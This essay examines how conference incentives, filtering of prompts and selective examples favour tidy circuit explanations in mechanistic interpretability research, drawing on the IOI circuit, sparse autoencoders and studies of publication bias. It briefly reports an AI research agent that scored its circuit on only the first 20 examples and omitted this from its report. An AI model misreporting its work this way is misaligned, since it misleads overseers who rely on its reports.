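# How publication and reviewing incentives favour clean mechanistic stories in interpretability research

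## How a circuit study is made and published

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal components compute its outputs. Researchers guess what each component does and test their guesses. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Most papers aim for less, typically identifying the components responsible for one thing a language model can do and explaining what each contributes.

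Critics suspect that the published explanations make models look easier to understand than they are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors from across the field, warns that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and analyse, and that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. A related problem, known in other sciences as publication bias, is the tendency for positive or striking results to be published more often than null or messy ones. A null result is a finding that an expected effect, mechanism or advantage did not appear. In interpretability, it might be a finding that no small set of parts accounts for a behaviour.

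### What researchers take apart

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. The list at a given layer and token position is an activation, and the series of activations at one position across the layers is the residual stream.

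Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For every position, a head distributes weight across that position and the earlier ones, reads mostly from where the weight is high, and writes the result into the residual stream. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a word when the weight on that word is high. The MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

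A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out one behaviour. Looking at attention weights alone can mislead them about which parts matter, so they intervene on the model to find the circuit.

The main tool is activation patching, which means replacing an internal signal with one from another input to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that activation carried information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats this for every component of interest.

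The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying a signal from a working run into a broken run tests whether the signal is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, breaking one changes nothing because the other still produces it, so a researcher who only breaks heads one at a time will miss both. If the answer needs both heads, restoring just one also changes nothing.

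The choice of prompts also affects what patching can find. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that register "the answer is a country", since that fact is the same in both sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result supports claims only about the model's behaviour on the prompts in the experiment.

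Ablation is similar to patching but cruder. It removes a component's contribution by replacing its signal with zero, an average, or a signal from another input. Many researchers prefer an average because zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received in training. Ablation is also the standard way to test a finished circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely what remains reproduces the full model's outputs.

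### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, November 2022), which describes a circuit in GPT-2 small. OpenAI released that model in 2019, and with 12 layers of 12 attention heads it was already tiny by 2022 standards. The team, most of it at Redwood Research, studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They chose this task, which they called indirect object identification (IOI), because it occurs in real language and a simple procedure solves it: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

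The team generated its sentences from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 and places and objects from short handmade lists. Every filler was a single token, so that positions lined up across sentences. The team measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

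From there the team worked back towards the input, first finding the heads that directly change the output, then the heads that feed into those, and so on. For this it developed path patching, a variant that changes a head's influence on chosen later components while holding the other heads fixed. The replacement signals came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, in which no name is the right answer. The search identified 26 heads in seven groups.

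| Group | Heads | Role in the published account |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that this name has occurred before |
| Previous Token | 2 | Pass information about each token to the position after it |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repetition by a second route, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name |
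| Name Mover | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are ablated |

The evidence for these roles is uneven and is strongest for the Name Movers. When the team simulated full attention to a name, that name appeared among the heads' top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, Wang and colleagues list further checks that they left out for lack of time. Three heads in those two groups have attention patterns so diffuse that the researchers label them "fuzzy".

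The paper's headline figure for the circuit's size is 1.1%, its share of all pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Both numbers are correct, but the smaller one makes the circuit sound much more compact.

To measure faithfulness, the team replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56 for the whole model, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Because this score compares averages over many sentences, a circuit can score well while doing badly on individual ones. The team also intervened only on attention heads, which left every MLP running. Removing the MLPs one at a time did little harm except in the first layer, but removing all the later ones together left the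 model unable to do the task, so they contribute something the circuit does not explain.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged this and other gaps. They did not understand why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do, or what layer normalisation (a rescaling step between components) contributes. They discovered the Backup Name Movers unexpectedly, when they ablated all three Name Movers and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated.

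That surprise led them to a harder test, completeness. If the circuit C contains everything the model M uses for the task, then removing the same set of heads K from both should leave them performing alike, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. The gap stayed small when the team removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but an automated search for the most damaging sets found a gap of 3.09, almost the size of the original effect. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, did about equally badly under the automated search. Its faithfulness was also comparable, so a good faithfulness score was not enough to distinguish the fuller circuit from the simpler one.

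The explanation did yield a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The team conceded that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda welcomed the work as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model, which suggests how few cases the field then had to generalise from.

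### Features instead of heads

Many later studies build circuits from units other than neurons and attention heads, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and an attention head can too. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, which are meant to be readable by people. *Latent Terms* (2026) describes the standard method, in which an encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ, and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023), an influential early case, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The reconstruction loses information, sometimes a lot. Sharkey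 and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers who read the features are therefore studying an approximation of the model, and the features that people find easy to read may not be the ones the model depends on.

### From behaviour to print, and where selection can enter

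Whichever parts it uses, a circuit study goes through much the same stages. Selection can enter at every one of them.

1. Choosing a behaviour: teams lean towards tasks they expect to be able to explain, a habit that Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability".
2. Choosing prompts: sentences that the model handles cleanly make convenient data, and the awkward ones may never enter the dataset.
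3. Analysing: researchers can try several measures, ablations and cut-offs and keep the combination that gives the tidiest circuit.
4. Writing: papers usually present the final explanation and leave out the hypotheses that failed along the way.
5. Reviewing: if reviewers prefer a complete story, partial ones get rejected, or their authors never submit them.
6. Reusing: later researchers build on the few circuits that already have a clear description, so the tidy cases gain influence.

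None of this requires dishonesty. The analysis stage in particular involves analytic flexibility, meaning that researchers can choose among several defensible settings and their choice can change the result. In the IOI paper, for example, the team dropped zero ablation because it gave noisy results. It took its averages from the three-name sentences because averages over the original ones still held information that helps with the task. It admitted heads to the backup group if their effect exceeded 2%, and it called that selection arbitrary. The paper gives sensible reasons for its choices, but another team could have chosen differently with equal justification. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that the choice between logits and probabilities alone can reverse the ranking of important components, and later researchers have found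 that faithfulness scores are sensitive to how the ablation is done.

Researchers can publish a finished circuit study in several venues, which reward different things. The main machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, review papers in yearly rounds. Workshops attached to those conferences take shorter or earlier-stage work. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that accepts submissions all year. Some laboratories publish long articles on their own websites, and researchers also post informal write-ups on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked forums where readers can comment.

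One study can appear in several venues. The ML Anthology index lists *Interpretability in the Wild*, the IOI paper, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022 and again at ICLR in 2023. Details can change between versions. The circuit has 28 heads in the abstract on the ICLR page but 26 in the preprint.

Smaller or messier findings tend to stay in informal outlets. Anthropic's interpretability team uses *Circuits Updates* (2025) to share minor points that it will probably never write a paper about, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. According to Lan and colleagues, critiques, replications and negative results are scattered across blog posts, social media threads and private correspondence, where people without the right connections rarely find them.

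Researchers also reuse published circuits as test cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to IOI for convenience, since the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a literature to compare against. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used six published circuit analyses, two of them on IOI, as an answer key for AI agents that explain what heads do. Parts of the key turned out to be doubtful. One head in the model Pythia-160M had the published label "previous-token head", yet in 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the preceding token only 42% of the time. The agents' underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could also recite the IOI heads and their roles from memory. An agent that agrees with the published account may therefore be repeating it, so its agreement is weak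 evidence that the account is right.

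## What reviewers and readers reward

Once a team has found a circuit, it has to write a paper and get it past reviewers. Much of the pressure towards a clean story at this stage comes from ordinary constraints. Papers are short, reviewers are busy, and researchers need publications to get jobs. Even a fair-minded reviewer can end up favouring the tidier paper.

### Space, time and careers

For 2026, ICML allowed eight pages for the main body of a submission and NeurIPS allowed nine, including figures. ICML sets no limit on appendices, so a team can put its failed hypotheses and the prompts on which its circuit did badly in an appendix, which few people read, instead of deleting them. ICLR tells its reviewers that they do not have to read supplementary material, although it suggests checking there before asking the authors a question.

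Those reviewers had about three weeks to review papers for the 2026 conference. ICLR received 19,814 papers, up from 11,672 the year before, and accepted 27% of them, down from 32%, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites an estimate by Pangram Labs that AI wrote 21% of the 75,800 reviews for 2026 outright. Lee suspects that a model trained on a literature full of successes will judge failures poorly, but has not tested the idea.

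Bau Lab's *Week 11*, a page from a course on interpretability, teaches students to write for reviewers and readers. The instructors compare this audience to a crowded marketplace and advise that the figures and captions alone should tell the main story. They describe two kinds of borderline paper. The "cockroach" is unexciting but well written, and reviewers often accept it because they can find no reason to reject it. The "puppy with six toes" is original but has one obvious flaw, and reviewers reject many papers of this kind.

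If the instructors are right, exciting reviewers matters less than giving them no flaw to point to. A team that finds components accounting for about half of a behaviour, and states plainly that it cannot explain the rest, has given them one. Conference organisers try to counter this. ICML tells reviewers that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations, though reviewers may not comply. Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers and works mostly on mechanistic interpretability, says in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that he does not know whether this openness makes a paper easier or harder to publish.

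Nanda writes that a first-author paper at a top conference can help a young researcher's career a good deal, especially if it is their first or second. Checking other people's results helps much less. Lan and colleagues call it "cleaning work" and argue that it brings little prestige to researchers already racing to finish novel papers before a deadline.

### What the conferences ask for

The written reviewing criteria are more favourable to unglamorous work than one might expect. ICLR asks whether a submission contributes new knowledge, and tells reviewers that failing to beat the best existing results is not alone a reason to reject. ICML and NeurIPS both state that originality does not require a new method and that insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. A careful re-examination of a known circuit therefore counts as original under these written criteria. ICML also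 asks reviewers to score soundness separately from impact, so a modest result can earn full marks for rigour.

Other instructions favour tidy work. ICML reviewers must consider whether the "overall narrative" is easy to follow, and ICML gives a paper with well-known results as one example of a strong reject. A replication that only confirms a famous circuit comes close to fitting that description. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether a submission is a complete piece of work or work in progress, and they may judge a paper that presents a partial circuit to be the latter. ICLR's sample of a good negative review gives four grounds for rejection, one of which is that the paper is "imprecise and unpolished".

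These demands are reasonable, and unclear papers waste readers' time. But a complete explanation is easier to present clearly than a partial one, so reviewers who reward clarity are partly rewarding teams for choosing a simpler behaviour to study.

The conferences treat negative results differently. ICML's form for ordinary papers does not mention them. NeurIPS introduced a contribution type for them in 2026, but warned that the bar for significance and originality is high. Researchers have to ground the result in deeper analysis, not just report that an experiment didn't turn out as they hoped, and the result has to surprise people by contradicting something widely believed. NeurIPS gives an example of a result that falls short, the finding that a linear classifier cannot separate classes whose boundary is curved. Researchers can prove this rigorously and explain it clearly, and it matters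 a lot, but it fails on originality because readers already know it or would expect it.

The papers that NeurIPS (2026) offers authors as good examples fit the same pattern. One, by Kleinberg and colleagues, proves that a risk score cannot satisfy several standard definitions of fairness at once. Another, by Zhang and colleagues, shows that the usual explanations of why trained models cope with new data fail for deep networks. Both are negative results with a strong, simple message.

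Suppose a team spends months looking for the circuit behind some unremarkable behaviour and finds that hundreds of components each contribute a little. Few people firmly believed otherwise, so the result surprises nobody and probably fails the originality test. Yet readers need such results to learn how often small circuits exist. TMLR is somewhat more welcoming to work that checks earlier findings, and gives a special certificate to papers whose main purpose is reproduction, provided they also add something substantial.

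### A paper as a narrative

Nanda's guide is useful evidence because he wrote it to show people who want to succeed in this field what a good paper looks like. He describes a good paper as a narrative built from one to three specific claims that share a theme, with everything else there to support them. He reasons that a finished project is usually a mess of results, confusions and loose ends, and that readers will remember a few sentences of it at most. If the authors do not choose what to leave out, readers may forget the most important part.

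This is a good defence of compression, but selection enters when authors choose their claims. Nanda suggests they ask which results would be most exciting to show someone. He also advises beginners to choose projects whose narrative is fairly obvious from the start. His example is a new method that beats the best existing one on some measure. A beginner who applied the advice to circuits would look for another behaviour like IOI, so the demand for a story would shape the research before the experiments began.

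Nanda warns against "elegant but false narratives" and says that looking for a great narrative tempts people to ignore results that contradict it. He advises authors to assume they have made a mistake and look for it, redo important experiments a second way, show randomly chosen examples as well as striking ones, and record which results they had before they formed the claim. Even these precautions may not be enough. In one of his own projects, he worked out the algorithm he expected a small network to use before the key evidence came in. He felt very confident of it, but later researchers found that the network was doing something else.

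He disagrees with how the field tends to judge novelty. He counts large replications of shaky findings, negative results on promising hypotheses and careful failed replications as novel because they change what a reader should believe. However, he thinks this conflicts with "the revealed preferences of many reviewers and researchers", meaning the preferences they show by what they choose, whatever they say they value. He adds that the emphasis on novelty encourages ambitious, shaky claims over simple, rigorous ones, and discourages researchers from properly establishing what an earlier paper only suggested.

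This is one experienced author's testimony, and the data he cites do not quite support it. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, the organisers gave some papers to two separate sets of reviewers and compared the decisions. This measures how often reviewers disagree, but it cannot show that they favour shiny work, because two panels could agree on every paper and share that bias, or disagree constantly without having it.

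Nanda himself also gives a respectable reason to discount failures. A project can fail because the researchers were incompetent or unlucky, so a reader learns little from the failure without some evidence that they knew what they were doing. The problem is acute for circuits. A team that finds no circuit may have studied a behaviour that doesn't have one, or it may have chosen poor prompts or an unsuitable ablation, whereas a circuit that reproduces the model's outputs is at least some evidence that the team's tools worked. Null results therefore need more supporting work than positive ones to be equally convincing, and researchers get less credit for that work.

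Nanda tells the people he mentors to do the best science they can for most of a project and then, near the end, present it in as conference-friendly a way as possible. If this makes the work noticeably worse, they can reverse the changes before posting the preprint. Readers of these preprints may therefore get a more candid account than the reviewers did.

### What one good case can prove

The most common complaint about circuit papers is that they cherry-pick examples, but this isn't a problem for existence proofs, which claim only that something happens at least once. One trustworthy example is enough to establish such a claim, even without a failure rate. Nanda's example is the IOI paper, whose discovery of the Backup Name Movers proved that self-repair happens.

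The reply works only as long as everyone remembers that the claim was about finding a case. Nanda notes that stronger statements make for more interesting papers, although they also require better evidence. Authors therefore have a motive to move from "we found a case" towards "models do this". Readers can also generalise too far on their own. Someone who has read a dozen papers, each explaining one behaviour well, may easily conclude that most behaviours have neat explanations. That conclusion would not follow even if every paper were honest, because nobody has counted the behaviours that teams tried to explain and gave up on.

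### Polished articles and rough notes

Researchers report some of the messy details outside the conferences, where there are no page limits and often no reviewers, but this depends on the format.

*Distill*, an online journal that stopped publishing regularly in 2021, set the pattern for polished articles with long explanations and interactive diagrams. Anthropic's interpretability team works in a similar style on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where *Towards monosemanticity* appeared. An interactive article can show far more than a conference paper. If it lets readers browse hundreds of features, they can find the dull and baffling ones for themselves. But these articles take a lot of work, and a team is unlikely to build interactive diagrams for an analysis that went nowhere, so the format probably does little to get failures reported.

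Rough notes take little effort to write, so they can include partial results and minor failures, as the lab-meeting remarks in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* do. Nanda, who much prefers writing blog posts to papers, thinks the standard paper format discourages researchers from including some of the most valuable things they learn from a project, because these are hard to defend. His examples are a misunderstanding that lasted for months, a fiddly step that took several attempts, and a hunch about what is really going on. He recommends putting these in an appendix or a companion post.

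Lan and colleagues observe that people on the LessWrong forum discuss and check one another's work because the community reads and shares what they write. They warn that a useful correction on chat servers or social media can disappear when somebody deletes the thread. When posts don't need approval, a hasty null result can be published as easily as a careful one, and a newcomer may not be able to tell them apart.

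### No common score

However well written a paper on a new image classifier is, other researchers will test the classifier on a public benchmark and drop it if its accuracy is poor. Interpretability has no benchmark that measures whether an explanation of a network is correct. Some researchers argue that the field has nevertheless adopted habits from the rest of machine learning, such as working quickly with little statistical evidence, that are safe only when a benchmark catches the mistakes. On this view, the field repeatedly embraces attractive methods and then spends years finding out what was wrong with them. A standard example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision.

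One experiment shows how convincing a wrong account can look. Researchers applied the usual methods of neuroscience, including removing parts and recording what changed, to a simple computer chip whose design is fully known. The analyses found plausible patterns but did not explain how the chip works.

Faithfulness did not separate the IOI circuit from a simpler rival, so it does not give reviewers a reliable score for whether a circuit is right. Researchers can also test methods on networks whose algorithm they already know, but they cannot be sure which algorithm a normally trained network learned, and a network forced to use a given algorithm may not resemble a normal one. Such tests are still worth having, and Lan and colleagues point to leaderboards for interpretability methods by Mueller and colleagues, but these tests do not yet let a reviewer look up whether a particular circuit is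 right. Without a score, reviewers have to rely more on how convincing the account is to read, which favours a clean narrative.

### What researchers have measured

Judging by a neighbouring field, a common score does not fully solve the problem. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed attempts to solve partial differential equations from fluid mechanics with machine learning. These equations describe how quantities such as velocity and pressure change over space and time. Ordinary numerical solvers can already handle them, so the main attraction of machine learning is speed, which anyone can measure.

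McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared machine learning with ordinary solvers, and 76 of them (93%) claimed that machine learning did better. But 60 of those 76 (79%) relied on a weak baseline. Some compared a rough machine-learned solution with a solver set to much higher accuracy, although the solver would also have been faster at lower accuracy. Others used an inefficient solver. When McGreivy and Hakim redid the comparison for ten articles with a stronger baseline, the ordinary solver did better in seven.

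McGreivy and Hakim also looked for missing negative results. In a random sample of articles, 232 had abstracts that mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. As a more direct test, they examined articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that researchers know to be slower than ordinary solvers on this kind of problem. Among the 76 articles that claimed to beat ordinary solvers, 61 reported relative speed or compute use in the abstract. Among 60 randomly chosen articles on the slower technique, only 5 did, though authors may see little reason to repeat what their colleagues already know. McGreivy and Hakim say that they have evidence of reporting bias, not proof. They blame both good intentions and bad incentives, since people who hope to show that machine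 learning is useful to science are less interested in reporting where it is not.

The best-known figures for science as a whole come from Fanelli (2010), *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*. Of 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis, 84% reported full or partial support for it, ranging from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. Fanelli later found that the overall share had risen from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007, although *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* points out that the absolute number of negative results did not fall.

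These percentages are weaker evidence of bias than they appear. Sensible researchers test hypotheses they expect to be true, so even an unbiased literature would contain more successes than failures. The 2010 study also found no significant link between positive results and a journal's impact factor, which counts against the view that prestigious venues do most of the filtering out of negative results.

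Studies in medicine test reviewers and editors more directly, because researchers there have seen the rejected manuscripts. Van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2014), in *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, followed 472 reports of drug trials submitted to eight journals. The journals published 20.9% of those with positive results and 20.5% of those with negative ones. After adjustment for other features of the trials, the odds of publication were equal, although the margin of error was wide enough to hide a moderate preference in either direction. The team concluded that the bias may arise mainly before submission. Consistent with this, Franco and colleagues, cited by Lee, found that researchers had never written up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation.

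However, *Peer review and the publication process*, citing older work by Mahoney, reports that reviewers tend to accept papers that confirm established theories and reject those that do not. The drug-trial study deserves more weight for medicine because it counted real decisions, but its findings may not apply to interpretability. All eight journals asked authors to register their trials, which helps editors distinguish a well-run trial with a null result from a badly run one. Reviewers of a failed search for a circuit usually have no such record.

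Nobody seems to have measured whether interpretability reviewers favour positive or tidy results. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no such study, though one may exist. The closest work examines papers that are already public. For instance, *Position* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers for whether they disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Such an audit can show what authors leave out of their papers, but not which papers reviewers rejected or which results researchers never submitted.

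A researcher could test whether reviewers favour complete explanations by sorting interpretability submissions by how complete an explanation they claim and comparing their scores. Paper Copilot has average scores for rejected and withdrawn papers as well as accepted ones, taken from OpenReview, the site where ICLR runs its reviewing. Separating tidiness from quality would be hard, since messy papers are sometimes just worse. An experiment could avoid that problem by giving reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with a full circuit and one with a partial circuit. Neither approach would capture the projects that teams abandoned before writing anything, and if medicine is a guide, most of the loss occurs at that stage.

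### Is a tidy debunking any different?

Defenders of the present system can point out that major conferences do publish criticism, so reviewers evidently do not require positive results. NeurIPS published *Sanity checks for saliency maps* by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, and ICML published a paper on interpretability illusions by Friedman and colleagues in 2024. Lan and colleagues rely on both papers for their warnings.

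Like a successful circuit paper, a successful debunking makes one surprising claim that a reader can repeat in a sentence, and backs it with a clear demonstration. NeurIPS has similar requirements for negative results, which must overturn a popular belief and come with an analysis of why. Reviewers therefore probably favour both for the same reason, though this is an inference from the criteria and a few examples. Nobody appears to have compared how neat and messy critiques fare in review.

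If the inference is right, published criticism will be an uneven guide to what goes wrong. A debunking needs a well-known target, so it tends to appear after a method has become popular and to focus on famous cases. A team that could explain only half of an obscure behaviour has no popular belief to overturn. If ten such teams worked separately and left their results unpublished, readers would miss evidence about how often the search for a circuit fails.

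## Choosing behaviours and examples, and counting the failures

Teams could give readers that evidence by publishing a failure rate, the share of attempted behaviours, prompts or examples for which a method gave no adequate explanation. To calculate one, a team needs a record of everything it tried, including the behaviours it gave up on, the prompts it dropped and the examples it chose not to publish.

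### Behaviours that suit the tools

Circuit studies tend to use similar tasks, in which a template generates the prompts and the answer is a single token, as in IOI or in completing "10 + 50 =". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most current methods trace the computation behind one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. A researcher can score a one-token answer by comparing two logits, but has no equally simple way to score how a model builds an argument over several paragraphs.

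Software reinforces the habit. Many methods need each prompt paired with an altered version that has the same number of tokens but a different answer. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say in *CircuitKIT* that the difficulty of writing such pairs has largely confined circuit discovery to a standard set of tasks. Their software library includes 16 tasks and can search for circuits on 15 of them. The exception tests whether models follow instructions and has no natural paired prompt. The library can also grade a new dataset green, yellow or red before the search begins, based partly on whether each answer is a single token and whether the model already answers correctly often enough. These checks save computing time and warn users about noisy results. But if a team drops every red dataset without reporting it, its method will appear to work nearly every time.

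The problem extends beyond interpretability. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI researchers often choose work because suitable datasets and tools already exist.

A narrow template can also make one behaviour look more uniform than it is. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four common tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentences, and found a circuit for each variant separately. For 136 pairs of variants, they then tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. Both circuits carried over in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

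Entity binding, where the model must recall which object is in which box, accounted for 101 of those pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. Results for the other tasks varied widely. Circuits carried over in both directions in all 9 pairs for continuing a repeated sequence, but in only 3 of 21 for IOI. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object scored 0.93 for faithfulness on its own prompts and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. A team that had tested only the first position would have had no reason to doubt the 0.93 when publishing it.

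Papers rarely list the behaviours that a team considered and rejected, so readers have to look for indirect evidence. The clearest is a sentence in the methods section that limits the study to single-token answers or to tasks the model does well. Rai and colleagues state both limits, and their arithmetic results cover only one of their three models. They reason that a circuit is only meaningful for something the model does reliably. That is sensible, but it means their results, like most in the field, describe models only on tasks they do well.

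### Prompts the model gets right

Within a task, a team may also discard prompts on which the model fails or is uncertain, since there may be no behaviour to trace. Other filters prevent measurement errors. CircuitKIT normally drops pairs of prompts that differ in length, because comparing them position by position would give spurious results. But the remaining prompts are more regular, and a circuit that accounts for them may not account for the discarded ones.

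Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a circuit can miss in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They generated 100,000 IOI prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong, and tested the published circuit as its discoverers had, by replacing the other heads' outputs with averages. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.956, where 1 means a match with the full model's average. It chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the remaining errors the circuit gave the correct name, which doesn't help explain why the model gave the wrong one. The errors were too few to change the average much.

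Filtering is only one cause. Gemma-2 gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the multiple-choice science questions used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Wrong answers also tend to win by a small margin, so a small disturbance can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equal margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but the gaps on IOI remained.

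The team could partly trace the causes of the missing errors. Adding back 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. For the 137 newly reproduced errors, the team then replaced the circuit's information about the object in the sentence, such as a bone, with information about a snack. This restored the right name in 107 cases. The object therefore sometimes affects which name the model picks, although it plays no role in the original account of the circuit. Researchers who studied only the correct prompts would have had little reason to look for this effect.

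Averaging can also hide differences among the prompts that a model answers correctly. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) report that a model uses different circuits for different prompts within the same task, and that the usual practice of averaging over many prompts hides these differences.

Careful authors report how many prompts they had before and after filtering. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how four models represent whether something is alive, gives the number retained. To find each circuit, it used 500 "high-margin" examples, on which the model strongly preferred one answer. As a check, the researchers repeated the search on 3,076 examples that had passed filtering for all four models, and the circuits again met their faithfulness threshold of 0.85. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on giving each model its own most favourable examples.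 But the check doesn't show whether the result holds for the discarded examples, because the shared set leaves out every example that was filtered out for any of the four models.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI research agent that scored its circuit on only the first 20 examples and left this out of its report. The discrepancy emerged when a second agent evaluated the circuit on the full dataset.

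### The strongest examples

Even after choosing behaviours and prompts fairly, a researcher still has to decide which examples to print. To explain what a neuron or SAE feature responds to, researchers usually show the text that activates it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this can be badly misleading. They looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from Quora, the ones that activated the neuron most were about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia gave the dates of historical events, and those from novels described characters taking out documents, business cards or walkie-talkies. Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear label for the neuron, and the other two would have contradicted it.

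The team then checked 25 randomly selected neurons using four collections of text. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were a neuron's strongest examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest examples, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Patterns were just as common when the team replaced the neuron with a random direction, meaning an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons in the layer. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for one thing, or that it is a more natural unit to study than a random mixture.

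Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the text collections, which each cover a narrow range of language, and partly to BERT, which represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction.

This was one model's representation of whole sentences, and SAE features may be less prone to the problem because training encourages them to activate rarely. In either case, researchers can easily check the label by showing text from more than one dataset and including examples that activate the feature weakly or moderately. If a figure shows only the top examples from a single dataset, readers can't tell whether the label also fits other text or weaker activations.

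Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that judging visualisations by eye also invites cherry-picking, intentional or not. They repeat an example about a neuron in an image network that responds to random noise. A method that constructs the ideal image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that activates it.

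Readers may not be able to detect this kind of selection from the finished work. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines a related technique, which explains a decision by describing a change to the input that would have reversed it. Even an auditor with a lot of access may be unable to distinguish cherry-picked explanations from ordinary variation. Reproducing an explanation doesn't help much, because it can't show whether anyone discarded alternatives. The analysis does not cover circuits, but the same difficulty seems likely to arise there, because a figure doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

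### Teams that state a rate

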